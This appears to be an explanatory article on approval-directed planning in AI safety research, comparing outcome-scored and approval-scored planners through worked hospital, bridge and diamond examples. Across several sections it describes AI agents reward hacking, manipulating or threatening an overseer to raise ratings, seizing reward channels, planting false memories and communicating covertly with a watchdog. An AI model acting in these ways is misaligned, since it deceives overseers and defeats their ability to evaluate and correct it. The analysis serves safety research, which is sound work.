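# Scoring plans by an overseer's approval instead of by predicted outcomes

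## How a planner can be scored by outcomes or by approval

Approval-directed planning is a proposal from AI safety research for how a capable system should choose what to do. A planner here is any system that searches for a plan and outputs it, whether or not it also carries the plan out. Most planners score a candidate plan by its predicted results. For example, a route finder estimates the arrival time, and a chess program estimates the chance of winning. An approval-directed planner instead scores a plan by how highly an overseer would rate it. The overseer can be a person, a committee or another AI model.

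Interest in scoring plans by approval comes from the worry that a powerful planner with a slightly wrong measure of success will tend to find plans that do well on the measure and badly for the people who wrote it. A planner that only outputs what an overseer would endorse may not need goals about the world. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Preferences about the world might return through the overseer's own reasons for approving, through the mechanism that predicts her approval, or through plans that win approval by misleading her.

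### The two rules

A planner consists of a search that proposes plans and an evaluator that gives each one a score. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who proposed approval-direction, makes this split explicit in *Abstract approval-direction*, where he defines an optimizer as a box that takes a description of a function f and returns some x for which f(x) is high. Nothing in the box depends on what f measures, so an engineer could swap the evaluator without changing the search.

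Write p for a plan and o for the way things turn out. Outcome-scored search follows the rule

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}[\,U(o) \mid p\,]$$

In words: choose the plan whose results have the highest expected score. U is a formula that gives a number to each possible outcome, and the expectation averages over outcomes according to how likely the planner thinks each of them is under p. Approval-scored search follows the rule

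$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; A(p)$$

The planner chooses the plan that it predicts the overseer would rate most highly. Christiano states his version for single actions. V(a) is how good the human operator would judge action a to be after reflecting on it, and the agent picks the action with the highest V(a).

Both rules end up giving each plan a number, so the algebra alone does not separate them. The difference lies in what the evaluator has to contain. For the outcome rule it needs a forecast of the world and a written-down formula for what counts as good. For the approval rule it needs a forecast of a judgement. Suppose the overseer rates every plan by the results she herself expects from it. Then

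$$A(p) = \mathbb{E}_H[\,U_H(o) \mid p\,]$$

where H marks her beliefs and her values. On this assumption the two rules can disagree for two reasons. Her sense of what counts as a good result may be better than the designers' formula, and her forecast of which plan will produce it may be worse than the planner's.

### A hospital waiting list

An invented example shows both kinds of disagreement. A hospital asks a planner to shorten its waiting list. The designers can measure only the recorded list, so U counts that. A manager acts as overseer and rates plans from 0 to 1.

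| Plan | Cut in recorded list | Cut in real waiting | Manager's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: evening clinics | 20% | 20% | 0.8 |
| B: an unfamiliar scheduling rule | 40% | 40% | 0.5 |
| C: striking off patients who miss one phone call | 60% | 0% | 0.1 |

Outcome scoring on the recorded list picks plan C, which shrinks the list by more than half but gets nobody treated any sooner. Plan B is the best plan, but approval scoring picks plan A because the manager sees at once what is wrong with C and cannot see why B works.

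Plan C is a case of reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method that relies on approval, uses the term for behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the system's designer would reject on understanding it. Changing U to count actual waiting would remove this failure, since outcome scoring would then pick B and beat approval scoring by 20 percentage points. But the hospital would have to notice that recorded waiting can differ from actual waiting, and find a way to measure the latter. The manager's rating guards against C even if nobody foresaw it.

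That protection also keeps the hospital from using plan B. The overseer's rating of 0.5 is reasonable, because she can hardly tell a scheduling rule that works for reasons she cannot follow from one that does not work. If somebody explained the rule well enough to raise her rating above 0.8, approval scoring would pick B. It would likewise pick C if a description hid the phone calls and raised C's rating above 0.8. This second case is manipulation of approval, which means raising a plan's rating by misleading or changing the overseer instead of improving the plan. The risk is small with three plans, but it is greater in a search through millions of plans, each with many possible descriptions.

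### Preferences over world states

Whether approval scoring rids a planner of preferences about the world depends on what counts as such a preference. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a usable test in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. When an agent with a preference over future states chooses between two courses of action, its choice depends only on the state of the world after the course of action is over, and more typically long after. With any other kind of preference, the choice can also depend on other things, including what happens along the way.

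His illustration reworks an example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, another to go back to pineapple, and so on. If the customer cares which pizza ends up on the table, the repeated swaps waste money. But the customer might have no interest in pizza and enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen, in which case the same payments buy cheap entertainment. The behaviour alone does not show whether the customer's preferences depend on the final pizza or on the waiter's trips.

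A preference over world states, then, is a ranking of plans that depends only on how the world ends up. If two plans p and q lead to the same final states with the same probabilities, the ranking must treat them as equal:

$$P(o \mid p) = P(o \mid q) \;\Rightarrow\; p \sim q$$

with o now standing for the final state alone. Back in the hospital, imagine two versions of plan A. In one, the manager agrees to the evening clinics in March. In the other, the planner books them behind her back and she never finds out. Suppose that by December both versions have produced the same list, the same treated patients and the same accounts, and that no trace of the deception remains. A planner whose preferences concern only the state of the world in December has to be indifferent between the two. A manager with both versions described to her would probably not be.

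Byrnes similarly contrasts "the humans will remain in control" with "the humans will ultimately wind up in control." Only the second reduces to a ranking of final states, and an AI could satisfy it by taking control away now and handing it back much later. He also thinks one agent can hold both kinds of preference. In his sketch, a safer paperclip-maximizing AI scores each plan on how many paperclips will eventually exist and on whether humans stay in control throughout, then combines the scores. Some of his readers would distinguish the two kinds differently, but the definition is precise enough to state the problem.

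Plan C also fits the idea of caring about outcomes, because the recorded list is as much a part of the world as the patients are. A planner that maximizes the recorded cut has a valid preference over world states, based on what a database contains.

Whether approval scoring ranks plans only by their expected end states depends on how the overseer rates them. If the manager rates plans solely by the list she expects to see in December, her ratings rank expected end states, and a planner that maximizes those ratings adopts that ranking. If she also marks plans down for deceit or for treating patients badly along the way, the planner's ranking depends on more than how things end.

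### What "approval" can mean

"Approval" can refer to several different quantities, and the case for approval scoring looks stronger or weaker depending on which one a speaker means.

Approval can mean what a fixed overseer would say if asked, as it does in Christiano's V. Nobody has to ask her, and her answer is fixed by definition, so nothing the planner does in the world can change it. But V is hard to define formally because, as Christiano notes, that requires formal definitions of both "the operator" and "upon reflection". The overseer can also be wrong, since she judges the plan partly from its description, and some descriptions may mislead her.

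Approval can also mean the rating the real overseer will give, such as the number the hospital manager will type into a form on Friday. That number is an event in the world, and the planner can influence it by what it does on Wednesday, for instance by sending her a flattering selection of figures. A planner that scores whole plans by the rating that will actually arrive is therefore an outcome-scored planner whose U is the number on the form.

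People can also collect ratings and use them as reward in training. Christiano describes such a scheme in *Concrete approval-directed agents* and stresses that a programmer could write the code today. The system carries out most of its learner's proposed actions without review. Occasionally it sends a description of the proposed action to a human operator, who scores it with help from as many AI assistants as she needs. Training pushes the learner towards actions that the operator would score highly if she reviewed them. In the detailed version, a second learner can challenge a proposal under review. The operator then scores both the proposal and the challenge at plus or minus one, and the system drops the proposal and asks for a new one.

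In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano acknowledges that training on real ratings creates an incentive to manipulate them, but says that in the approval-directed case this incentive applies only when a human looks at the action, not when the system carries it out. This leaves much less room for manipulation, though an action whose description alone distorts the operator's judgement could still be rated too highly. What the trained system ends up aiming at can also differ from what the ratings reward. Farquhar and colleagues say their own method removes the training incentive for a certain kind of reward hacking but does not guarantee that an agent will never do it.

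### Whole plans, single steps, and when the rating comes

An overseer can rate a whole plan at once or rate each step as it comes up. Rating whole plans lets her see where the steps are heading, but it also gives the planner many more candidates to search. With ten options at each of six stages, there are a million possible plans, while a planner that settles one stage at a time compares only sixty options. Each extra candidate is another chance for the planner to find something the overseer rates too highly.

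Rating a plan step by step also has a weakness, as plan C shows. The plan gets 0.1 when the manager sees it whole. But if she sees one step at a time, the first is to phone every patient to confirm that they still want the appointment, which sounds sensible. The next steps are to flag the patients who did not answer and then to close the flagged entries. A busy manager might approve every step. Rating steps protects her only if she judges each one by where it is likely to lead.

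*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Ought, a research organisation committed to building process-based systems, describes a related contrast. Process-based systems break a task into parts that people can understand, and people supervise the reasoning steps directly, while outcome-based systems learn end to end from supervision of the final result. Ought places real systems on a spectrum between the two. One practical advantage of process-based systems is that they work where no outcome is available to train on, as in long-range forecasting or policy decisions.

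Timing matters as much as size. Foresight approval is a rating that the overseer gives before the results are in, from how good the step looks. Hindsight approval is a rating that she gives after seeing real or simulated results. Say the hospital waits a year and then asks the manager to rate what happened, with only the recorded list in front of her. Plan C, down 60%, now comes out on top. Plan B overtakes A as well, so hindsight corrects her undervaluing of the scheduling rule while it destroys her protection against the phone calls. In symbols, her rating has become a function of the plan and the outcome together, and the planner maximizes

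$$\mathbb{E}[\,A(p, o) \mid p\,]$$

which is the outcome rule again, with the manager's reaction to the results in the place of U (and with p included, so that she can still object to the means if she knows about them). For this reason Farquhar and colleagues require that the approval in their method not depend on observing what the agent's action actually led to. They allow the overseer almost anything else. She may consult prediction markets or commission a whole research project before giving her rating, so long as she does not wait to see how the action turned out.

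### Where the question came from

In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to giving an AI a utility function. He argued that approval of actions would be easier to define than a goal and more forgiving of mistakes. The proposal led to a line of work on training, part of which Byrnes traces in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. According to Byrnes, the writer Holden Karnofsky discussed process-based supervision and credited the idea mainly to Christiano, and the idea is now also called MONA.

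Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, approaches a related question from engineering practice. He describes AI services that design things for people. One component turns a conversation into a specification, another generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against objectives and constraints, and people decide what to build. He argues that no component has the task of optimizing a utility function over states of the world. Unlike in Christiano's proposal, the search scores designs by their predicted performance, and people judge them afterwards, though models of human approval and disapproval help to drop bad options early. Drexler suggests that Christiano's agents could also use such models, learned from the vast written record of people reacting to what others do.

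He also saw that a system which only gives advice can still have a reason to manipulate. Let d be a piece of advice and q(d) the probability that the client accepts it, and count the result of rejected advice as zero. An adviser optimized for actual results maximizes

$$q(d)\cdot \mathbb{E}[\,U(o) \mid d \text{ accepted}\,]$$

and can raise this product by making the advice more persuasive. Suppose an honest account of the scheduling rule has a one-in-two chance of convincing the hospital manager and an exaggerated account nine in ten. With a real cut of 40 points, honesty scores 20 and exaggeration 36. Drexler's remedy is to drop q(d) and optimize for results on the condition that the client accepts. Both accounts then score 40, and exaggeration gains nothing. The system can go further and offer a menu of options with their costs, benefits and risks, without pushing the client towards any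 of them. He does not expect the market to choose this design unaided, since competition may well favour advisers that are good at being believed.

The debate since then has produced three main positions. Christiano argues that an overseer's approval of actions can replace goals about the world, so a planner can be useful without pursuing any particular future. His critics reply that a strong enough search for the highest-rated plan will find plans that fool the evaluator instead of good plans. Farquhar and colleagues argue that approval helps if training credits each step only with its own rating and the overseer gives that rating before seeing the results, though even then the agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

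## The case that approval replaces goals about the world

Christiano published his proposal in December 2014, in an essay now available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. The essay describes an AI agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and when Arthur is unsure how Hugh would rate an action, it averages over the ratings he might give.

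Christiano imagines many agents like Arthur working from predictions of Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself. Since Hugh's deliberation is hypothetical, it can be far more careful than real supervision. The imagined Hugh can use powerful computers and a staff of assistants, and he can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second. He can also judge much smaller decisions than a real supervisor would, such as which lines a chess program explores before it picks a move. Christiano also allows him the benefit of hindsight, which Farquhar and colleagues later ruled out.

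Arthur never acts on a good idea that Hugh would not appreciate, which limits how well it can do. Christiano still expected approval-direction to capture the benefits of goal-directed behaviour in most situations.

### Why approval might be safer than a goal

Christiano's main safety argument is that designers' mistakes are less dangerous in an approval-directed agent than in an agent with a goal. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and would judge actions only superficially, Arthur, the agent, does sloppy work and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from people who would correct it. Christiano thinks that many other errors, including errors in how the agent reasons about Hugh, would also leave an approval-directed agent inert instead of hostile, except when Hugh approves of actions that conceal the mistake.

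Arbital's page on act-based agents extends this argument to all agents that follow a user's short-term preferences about what to do next, which Christiano calls "act-based". Besides approval-directed agents, these include imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of an action that kills her. Christiano describes a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours around the right behaviour, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating her. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater should end up at the right behaviour.

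By Christiano's account in the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system that predicts people might learn a general rule, such as that humans approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, and get the utility slightly wrong. It could then predict approval for a plan that kills the users. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, so the dispute is about how hard it would be for a machine to notice the mistake. He still thought it easy to predict that people won't endorse actions that leave them dead.

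Another commenter, Ryan Carey, pointed out that the crater helps an agent that samples from the kinds of things people do more than it helps one that optimizes. Suppose one action in a million is a catastrophe that Arthur's model of Hugh wrongly rates at 0.99, and no harmless action scores above 0.95. An agent that picks at random chooses the catastrophe once in a million choices on average, while an agent that searches all million actions for the highest rating chooses it every time. So the argument works well for errors that make the ratings less discriminating, like Hugh's apathy, but badly for an error that gives one terrible action the highest rating.

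Christiano also argues that approval-direction locks in few design decisions. An AI given the wrong goal, a bad prior or a bad way of handling infinite quantities may never correct the mistake by itself. An approval-directed agent can put off such questions until they matter and then do what Hugh would approve of. If Hugh wants it to, it will look for flaws in its own design and repair them. It can even replace its overseer with a better one. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano applies this to an AI that considers dissecting its user's brain to learn everything in it. The agent doesn't do it because the user would obviously disapprove. Likewise, an agent that believes it could serve people better by staying on will still shut down if they would rate shutting down more highly.

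This works only if Hugh recognizes the flaw when he considers it and Arthur predicts his verdict correctly. If Hugh would endorse a bad decision rule, the agent keeps it. The claim that designers need not commit to a theory of rational choice also needs a qualification. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (*Synthese*, 2019) studies an overseer who rates actions by their expected utility. Two decision theories then guide the agent: the one it uses to pursue a high score, and the one the overseer uses to calculate an action's expected utility. Which of them describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation.

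Christiano thinks the most important argument for feasibility is that Hugh has to judge only an action. To judge a whole future, Hugh might have to evaluate billions of years of history and societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To judge Arthur's next action well enough, he needs to know only what Arthur knows. Christiano gives the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose Arthur's evidence makes box A 70% likely to hold it. Long investigation might reveal that the diamond is in box B, but Arthur can't act on evidence it lacks. If Hugh had the same evidence as Arthur, he would favour box A, so predicting his opinion leads Arthur to the same choice as predicting where the diamond is.

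The comparison fails if Arthur knows something Hugh doesn't. If Arthur has seen the diamond go into box B and Hugh has not, predicting Hugh's opinion gives the wrong box. Christiano accepts that this is a key question, and asks whether people with AI assistants can come to understand everything their AI systems understand.

Christiano's answer relies partly on the argument that agent and overseer can improve together. Designers start with a simple agent and a simple overseer, and each generation of agents helps prepare a stronger overseer for the next. He says this requires only that the early overseers approve of stronger ones and can recognize appropriate improvements. That requirement is demanding if improvements are hard to distinguish from subtle changes of values.

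### Learning approval from examples

Christiano describes how approval-direction might work with different kinds of AI. The easiest case is a system that can estimate the probability of any sentence in ordinary language. The designers ask it how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to answer. They repeat the question for each action and choose the one with the highest rating. A harder case is a system that can only learn from labelled examples and predict the labels of new ones.

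For this case, Christiano proposes a protocol that uses `approval[T](a)`, the approval of action a at time step T. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of its observations and of these approval values. At step T, it takes the action with the highest expected `approval[T](a)`, advances to the next step, and records what it observes. Hugh may at any point enter an approval value for any action at any time step, including steps long past and actions Arthur didn't take, and Arthur then updates its model.

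A sufficiently clever Arthur will work out that `approval[T](a)` refers to whatever Hugh later types in. That might seem to give it a reason to control what Hugh types. Christiano says it will make no such effort, and contrasts it with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and acts to maximize its expected total reward. In simplified form, the two rules are

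$$\text{AIXI:}\quad \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,r_T + r_{T+1} + \dots \mid a\,]$$

$$\text{Arthur:}\quad \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,\text{approval}_T(a)\,]$$

AIXI evaluates an action by the rewards it predicts will follow, so it gains by seizing the reward channel. Arthur's rule doesn't include later ratings, so Arthur gains nothing by giving up approval now for more later. The rule also doesn't account for how taking an action would change Hugh's answer. Arthur forecasts the ratings Hugh will give, if he gives any, and reads each action's rating from that forecast.

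Christiano adds in brackets that the forecast depends on Arthur's predictions about itself, since what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now. A small invented example shows how much this matters. Arthur can file a report or threaten Hugh. Hugh would rate the report 0.8 in any case. He would rate the threat 0 if Arthur had not made it, and 1 if Arthur had, because he would be frightened. AIXI, with these ratings as its rewards, makes the threat and collects a 1. Now let p be the probability that Arthur's forecast gives to Arthur making the threat. Then

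$$\mathbb{E}[\text{approval}_T(\text{report})] = 0.8, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{approval}_T(\text{threat})] = p$$

If Arthur expects to behave honestly, p is small and it files the report. But if it comes to expect, with more than 80% confidence, that it will threaten Hugh, the threat scores higher and Arthur makes it. Arthur has no reason to bring about that expectation, but nothing in the rule corrects it once it forms. Christiano considered the protocol "quite a lot better than AIXI" but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

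In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the AI researcher Abram Demski writes that an agent that predicts its reward has an incentive to hack whatever supplies it. Designers can remove that incentive by making the agent score future plans with its current utility function, because a plan to rewrite that function usually scores badly under it. But if the function measures how much a human likes the plan, the agent can often still manipulate the human. Demski says approval-directed agents avoid this by maximizing approval of individual actions instead of planning to maximize approval overall.

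Byrnes restates the idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). The human evaluates the plan as she is now, so she scores a plan to brainwash her before any brainwashing has happened. He sees the same mechanism in human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend wants that friend's approval but would not want to get it by a trick, because even as he considers the trick, he imagines the friend being appalled. Byrnes takes this as a sign that the mechanism is compatible with powerful intelligence.

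Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build such an AI safely. It might evaluate billions or trillions of plans, in terms that no person could read, so a learned model has to judge them in the human's place. Like Demski, Byrnes asks what happens when the model's judgments differ from the human's. He rejects the training methods Christiano developed for this problem and says he has no plan of his own.

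### The bridge example

Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings honestly and still make a bad decision if Hugh rates in the wrong way. Christiano's example is a bridge that Arthur could drive across. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Driving across is best if the bridge is sound, and staying off is best if it isn't. Arthur therefore expects a rating of 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for staying off, and drives across.

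Arthur can learn from the ratings which action is most likely to be right, but not how bad it would be to be wrong. Driving loses one point if the bridge collapses, the same as staying off loses if the bridge is safe. Christiano suggests that Hugh give ratings that reflect the value of the possible outcomes, with a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for needless caution. In the table, that penalty is 0.005.

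| | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, best-action rating | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Stay off, best-action rating | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Drive, graded rating | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Stay off, graded rating | 0.995 | 1 | about 0.995 |

With graded ratings, Arthur stays off the bridge only if the penalty for needless caution is small enough. If that penalty is c, the expected rating for staying off is 1 − 0.99c, which beats the 0.99 expected for crossing only when c is below about 0.0101. If Hugh deducted 0.05 for needless caution, Arthur would still cross.

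Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to give the top rating to the action that was best given the information Arthur had. Driving then gets a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Christiano recommends using both remedies, and notes that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. Both remedies make Hugh's job harder than naming the best action. Graded ratings also make the quantity that Arthur maximizes depend on Hugh's preferences about outcomes, such as how much worse a collapse is than a delay.

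### What could go wrong with Hugh

The 2014 essay ends with three problems that concern the overseer. One is that Hugh might stop caring about the real world, or decide that he is living in a simulation, if he thinks for a very long time or discovers that he exists only in a thought experiment. Christiano suggests keeping the imagined deliberation short and ordinary, such as a few hours at a desk. This gives up part of the advantage that hypothetical thinking was supposed to have over real supervision.

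The designers might also specify the wrong overseer. A rational impostor would approve only of actions that look reasonable to the real Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice and fix the bug. Arthur would then behave well until the impostor no longer had to worry about Hugh. Christiano thinks this unlikely, since a botched definition of Hugh will probably fail to describe anyone intelligent. He is less sure when Arthur learns from examples, because another person might enter false ratings in the approval records, and Arthur might act on those ratings as soon as it expects them.

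The remaining problem is that Arthur might not be able to work out what Hugh approves of. Christiano doubts that this is serious. Even a weak reasoner can learn that people tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them, and when Arthur is unsure, Hugh can approve of Arthur asking him.

### A second learner that can object

The design in *Concrete approval-directed agents* replaces the imagined Hugh with a real operator and two learners, here called the proposer and the challenger. The system carries out 99% of proposals immediately and shows the other 1% to the challenger first. If the challenger doesn't object, it scores 0 and the action goes ahead. If it objects, the system calls in the operator. She can start further approval-directed agents to help her, which always show their proposals to a challenger before acting. She then gives the proposal and the objection each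 a score of plus or minus one.

Under these payoffs, if the challenger puts the probability that the operator will side with it at q, an objection earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is positive only when q is above one half. So it should call her in when it expects to persuade her. The proposer gets a score only after a challenge, so training favours proposals that survive one.

Christiano lists three hopes that the design depends on. The AI has to be nearly as good at explaining its choices as at making them. The operator, with help from other agents, has to be able to judge those explanations as well as she could if she were as smart as those agents. And no proposer can learn to make bad proposals that are immune to criticism. The first hope already fails for many systems. For example, a drone that has learned to fly by trial and error can't tell an operator why a particular motor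 command was appropriate.

The third led Christiano to revise the design. He had recommended that a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" filter whatever the learners sent to the operator. He dropped this idea after realizing that the smarter learners might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, so its limited intelligence guaranteed nothing. He said this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come."

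### Whether taking the top-rated action is itself a goal

Readers of the proposal soon asked whether an agent that goes through all its actions and picks the highest-rated one is pursuing a goal after all. Issa Rice collects several versions of this objection in *Possibility of act-based agents*. An agent trying to maximize approval would seem to have the usual reason to trick its overseer. The *Synthese* paper defines an approval-directed agent as one whose goal is to maximize the score it receives from an overseer.

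In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano admits that approval is only a proxy for good consequences and that the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The highest-rated action might be one that the overseer misunderstands, or one whose description breaks into her computer when she opens it. An approval-maximizer looks for such actions. But he thinks the agent has far fewer ways to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose, because the overseer rates actions rather than consequences. She can also get help from AI systems as capable as the agent, for instance by moderating an argument between two agents with rival proposals. Before she looks at anything dangerous, she can use slightly weaker systems to find flaws in the rating process. If the agent's internal steps also follow her approval, it may never search for tricks.

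Rice also reports the reply that the agent searches over single actions, so it can't choose a long scheme for brainwashing the overseer unless each step would win approval by itself. Rice notes that this depends on what counts as one action. Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action, and an action that broad could include a whole scheme.

The replies support the claim that an approval-directed agent maximizes something that gives it little reason to steer the world, not the broader claim that it doesn't maximize at all. Christiano didn't consider the problem fatal, but he wrote that he would feel more comfortable with systems that don't apply their ingenuity to finding ways to exploit their users.

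### Getting such an agent from training

The 2014 essay also doubted that developers could produce an approval-directed agent by black-box search, which means trying many possible agents and selecting among them by behaviour alone. Data on approval is scarce, and the search gives developers no control over how the agent works inside. An agent that maximizes reported approval in the tests might do something else later, just as humans do not reliably maximize reproductive fitness even though evolution selected for it.

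By 2016 Christiano had withdrawn this conclusion. In a note added to the essay, he wrote that powerful black-box search could probably produce approval-directed agents, as could gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's weights step by step to improve its score. His priority was now to make this work or to understand exactly what prevented it. The change made the proposal much more widely applicable, since developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, but he didn't argue in the note that the old difficulties had gone away.

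One possible obstacle is an agent with two learned parts, which Christiano describes in Arbital's *Optimization and goals*. The first part picks the action that seems most approved, given the agent's memory, and the second updates the memory after each observation. Developers train both to maximize the sum of the ratings over all steps. The first part never looks ahead, but the second has to, because a good memory keeps facts that will be useful later.

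During training, the actions come from earlier versions of the agent, so a change in memory can't affect what happens in the world until the agent is in use. The memory part might then store a false record that the user asked the agent to write down some fact. The agent gets poor ratings for a few steps while it writes the fact down, but it remembers the fact from then on and earns higher ratings over the long run. In an extreme example that Christiano calls facetious, the agent falsely remembers a request to build another AI devoted to maximizing its future reward. The agent again has a long-term goal, even though it always chooses the action that seems to have the highest approval at the time.

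Christiano considered training the memory only for its usefulness at the next step. This removes the incentive to plan but relies on the optimistic assumption that the same memory will also be useful over longer periods. The overseer could instead approve each change to the memory, but then engineers would have to work out how the system should store its knowledge. He thought it premature to conclude that every intelligent system must have goals. He was equally wary of a design that works only while the system is good enough to be useful but not yet good enough to find such plans.

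## The case that approval scoring searches for ways to fool the evaluator

Christiano wrote in 2014 that if a planner were smarter than its overseer expected, the only problem would be that it couldn't use all of its intelligence to make excellent plans. He thought trial and error could fix that. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in a series of essays in 2022. He expects a planner smarter than its overseer to use the extra intelligence to find plans the overseer wrongly rates highly.

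Turner objects to a design he calls grader-optimization, where "grader" means the evaluator. A system is a grader-optimizer if its planner optimizes mainly or only for the evaluator's output. He includes approval-directed agents that have a rich set of actions to choose from, and proposed AIs that would maximize what an idealized humanity would say about each plan.

Suppose designers who want diamonds take a smart person's best guess at how many a plan would yield, and build a planner that looks for plans with high guesses. Turner says this planner is aligned to the guesses, so it makes diamonds only when doing so gets a high guess. He denies that the guess is even a close substitute for diamonds. He expects that a diamond fanatic made superintelligent would produce diamonds, whether the fanatic preferred pink stones or white ones, but he does not expect this of a superintelligent planner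 that maximizes somebody's guesses.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner's main example is a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother and chooses the plan it rates highest. At first both boys study. As evaluation-child gets a little smarter, he notices that the model gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher. So he studies slightly less and spends more time in the gym. Much later he works out in detail how the model produces its ratings and discovers that if he writes certain strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at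 63 degrees, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child could make the same discovery but would have no use for it, because writing the symbols isn't hard work.

Evaluation-child does all this without touching or even speaking to his mother. Turner stresses that his argument does not depend on physical tampering. A plan's score could be the rating that Albert Einstein would give it if he thought about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so a planner can't tamper with him, but it can still search for plans that he would have misjudged.

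Ordinary planning doesn't make someone a grader-optimizer. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but his goal is to have a good day. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. Turner also excludes the use of ratings in training from his argument. An agent rewarded with ratings during training need not end up aiming at them.

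### A fourth plan for the hospital

In the hospital example, the manager gave her highest rating, 0.8, to plan A, the evening clinics, and only 0.1 to plan C, striking off patients who miss one phone call. A new plan, D, consists of the same phone calls and deletions as C but is described as "record validation". The manager knows that hospital records contain duplicates and patients who have moved away, so she rates D 0.9. Approval-scored search therefore picks D, which has the same results as C.

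The defence in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* is that the overseer judges each plan as she is now. That works against plans that would change the manager when carried out. It doesn't stop plan D, which leaves her unchanged and gets its 0.9 from her present judgement. Turner makes the same distinction. Evaluation-child also judges every possible future with his current model of his mother, and the blackboard symbols still score highest.

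A more careful manager would ask what "record validation" involves and then rate D as low as C. The search would then pick the next plan that she overrates. How bad this gets depends on how many plans the search covers and how large her worst mistakes are.

### How the error grows with the search

An option that comes top of many ratings has probably been overrated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. To see its size, give every plan a true value V and a rating error ε, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator reports R = V + ε, and the search takes the plan with the highest R. Because V and ε have the same spread, any given rating is on average half value and half error. If $m_N$ is the expected largest of N standard normal draws, the top rating averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_N$, and for the chosen plan

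$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = \mathbb{E}[V] = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Plans searched | Average error in the chosen plan | Average true value of the chosen plan | True value if ratings were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the search widens, the chosen plan becomes more overrated, but its true value also rises. This holds even with a much worse evaluator. If the errors have three times the spread of the values, the highest-scoring plan out of a million has an average error of about 13.8 and an average true value of about 1.5, compared with a true value of 0.5 from a search of ten. So the curse alone doesn't make a wide search worse than a narrow one.

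The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Huge errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the evaluator rates 999 plans in 1,000 exactly right and overrates the remaining one by at least 10 points. For any x above 10, the chance that it overrates that plan by more than x points is 10/x, so the errors are heavy-tailed. True values are standard normal as before, so an overrated plan practically always scores higher than the plans rated correctly.

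| Plans searched | Chance of at least one misfire | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 0.0 |

Searching more plans improves the chosen plan up to a point, but searching further erases the gain. The plan chosen from a million typically has a rating above 10,000, yet on average it is no better than one picked at random.

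Bayes' rule shows why. Write φ for the density of true values and f for the density of errors. After the evaluator reports a rating r, the probability of a true value v is proportional to

$$\varphi(v)\,f(r-v)$$

If the errors are heavy-tailed in this way and r is very large, f(r − v) is almost the same for every plausible v, so the rating is almost no evidence of the plan's value. With standard normal errors, f(r − v) is proportional to $e^{rv - v^2/2}$. For large r, this rises steeply with v over the plausible range, so a high rating is still good evidence of a good plan.

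The blackboard symbols, which score 10 million on a scale where good plans get 8 or 9, are a heavy-tailed misfire. Turner's prediction thus relies on a claim about the worst mistakes that people, or models of people, make when they judge plans, and the optimizer's curse does not establish that claim. In one respect the calculation understates the risk of approval scoring, because it draws plans at random. A planner that studies its evaluator might find the one misfire in a thousand without checking a thousand plans.

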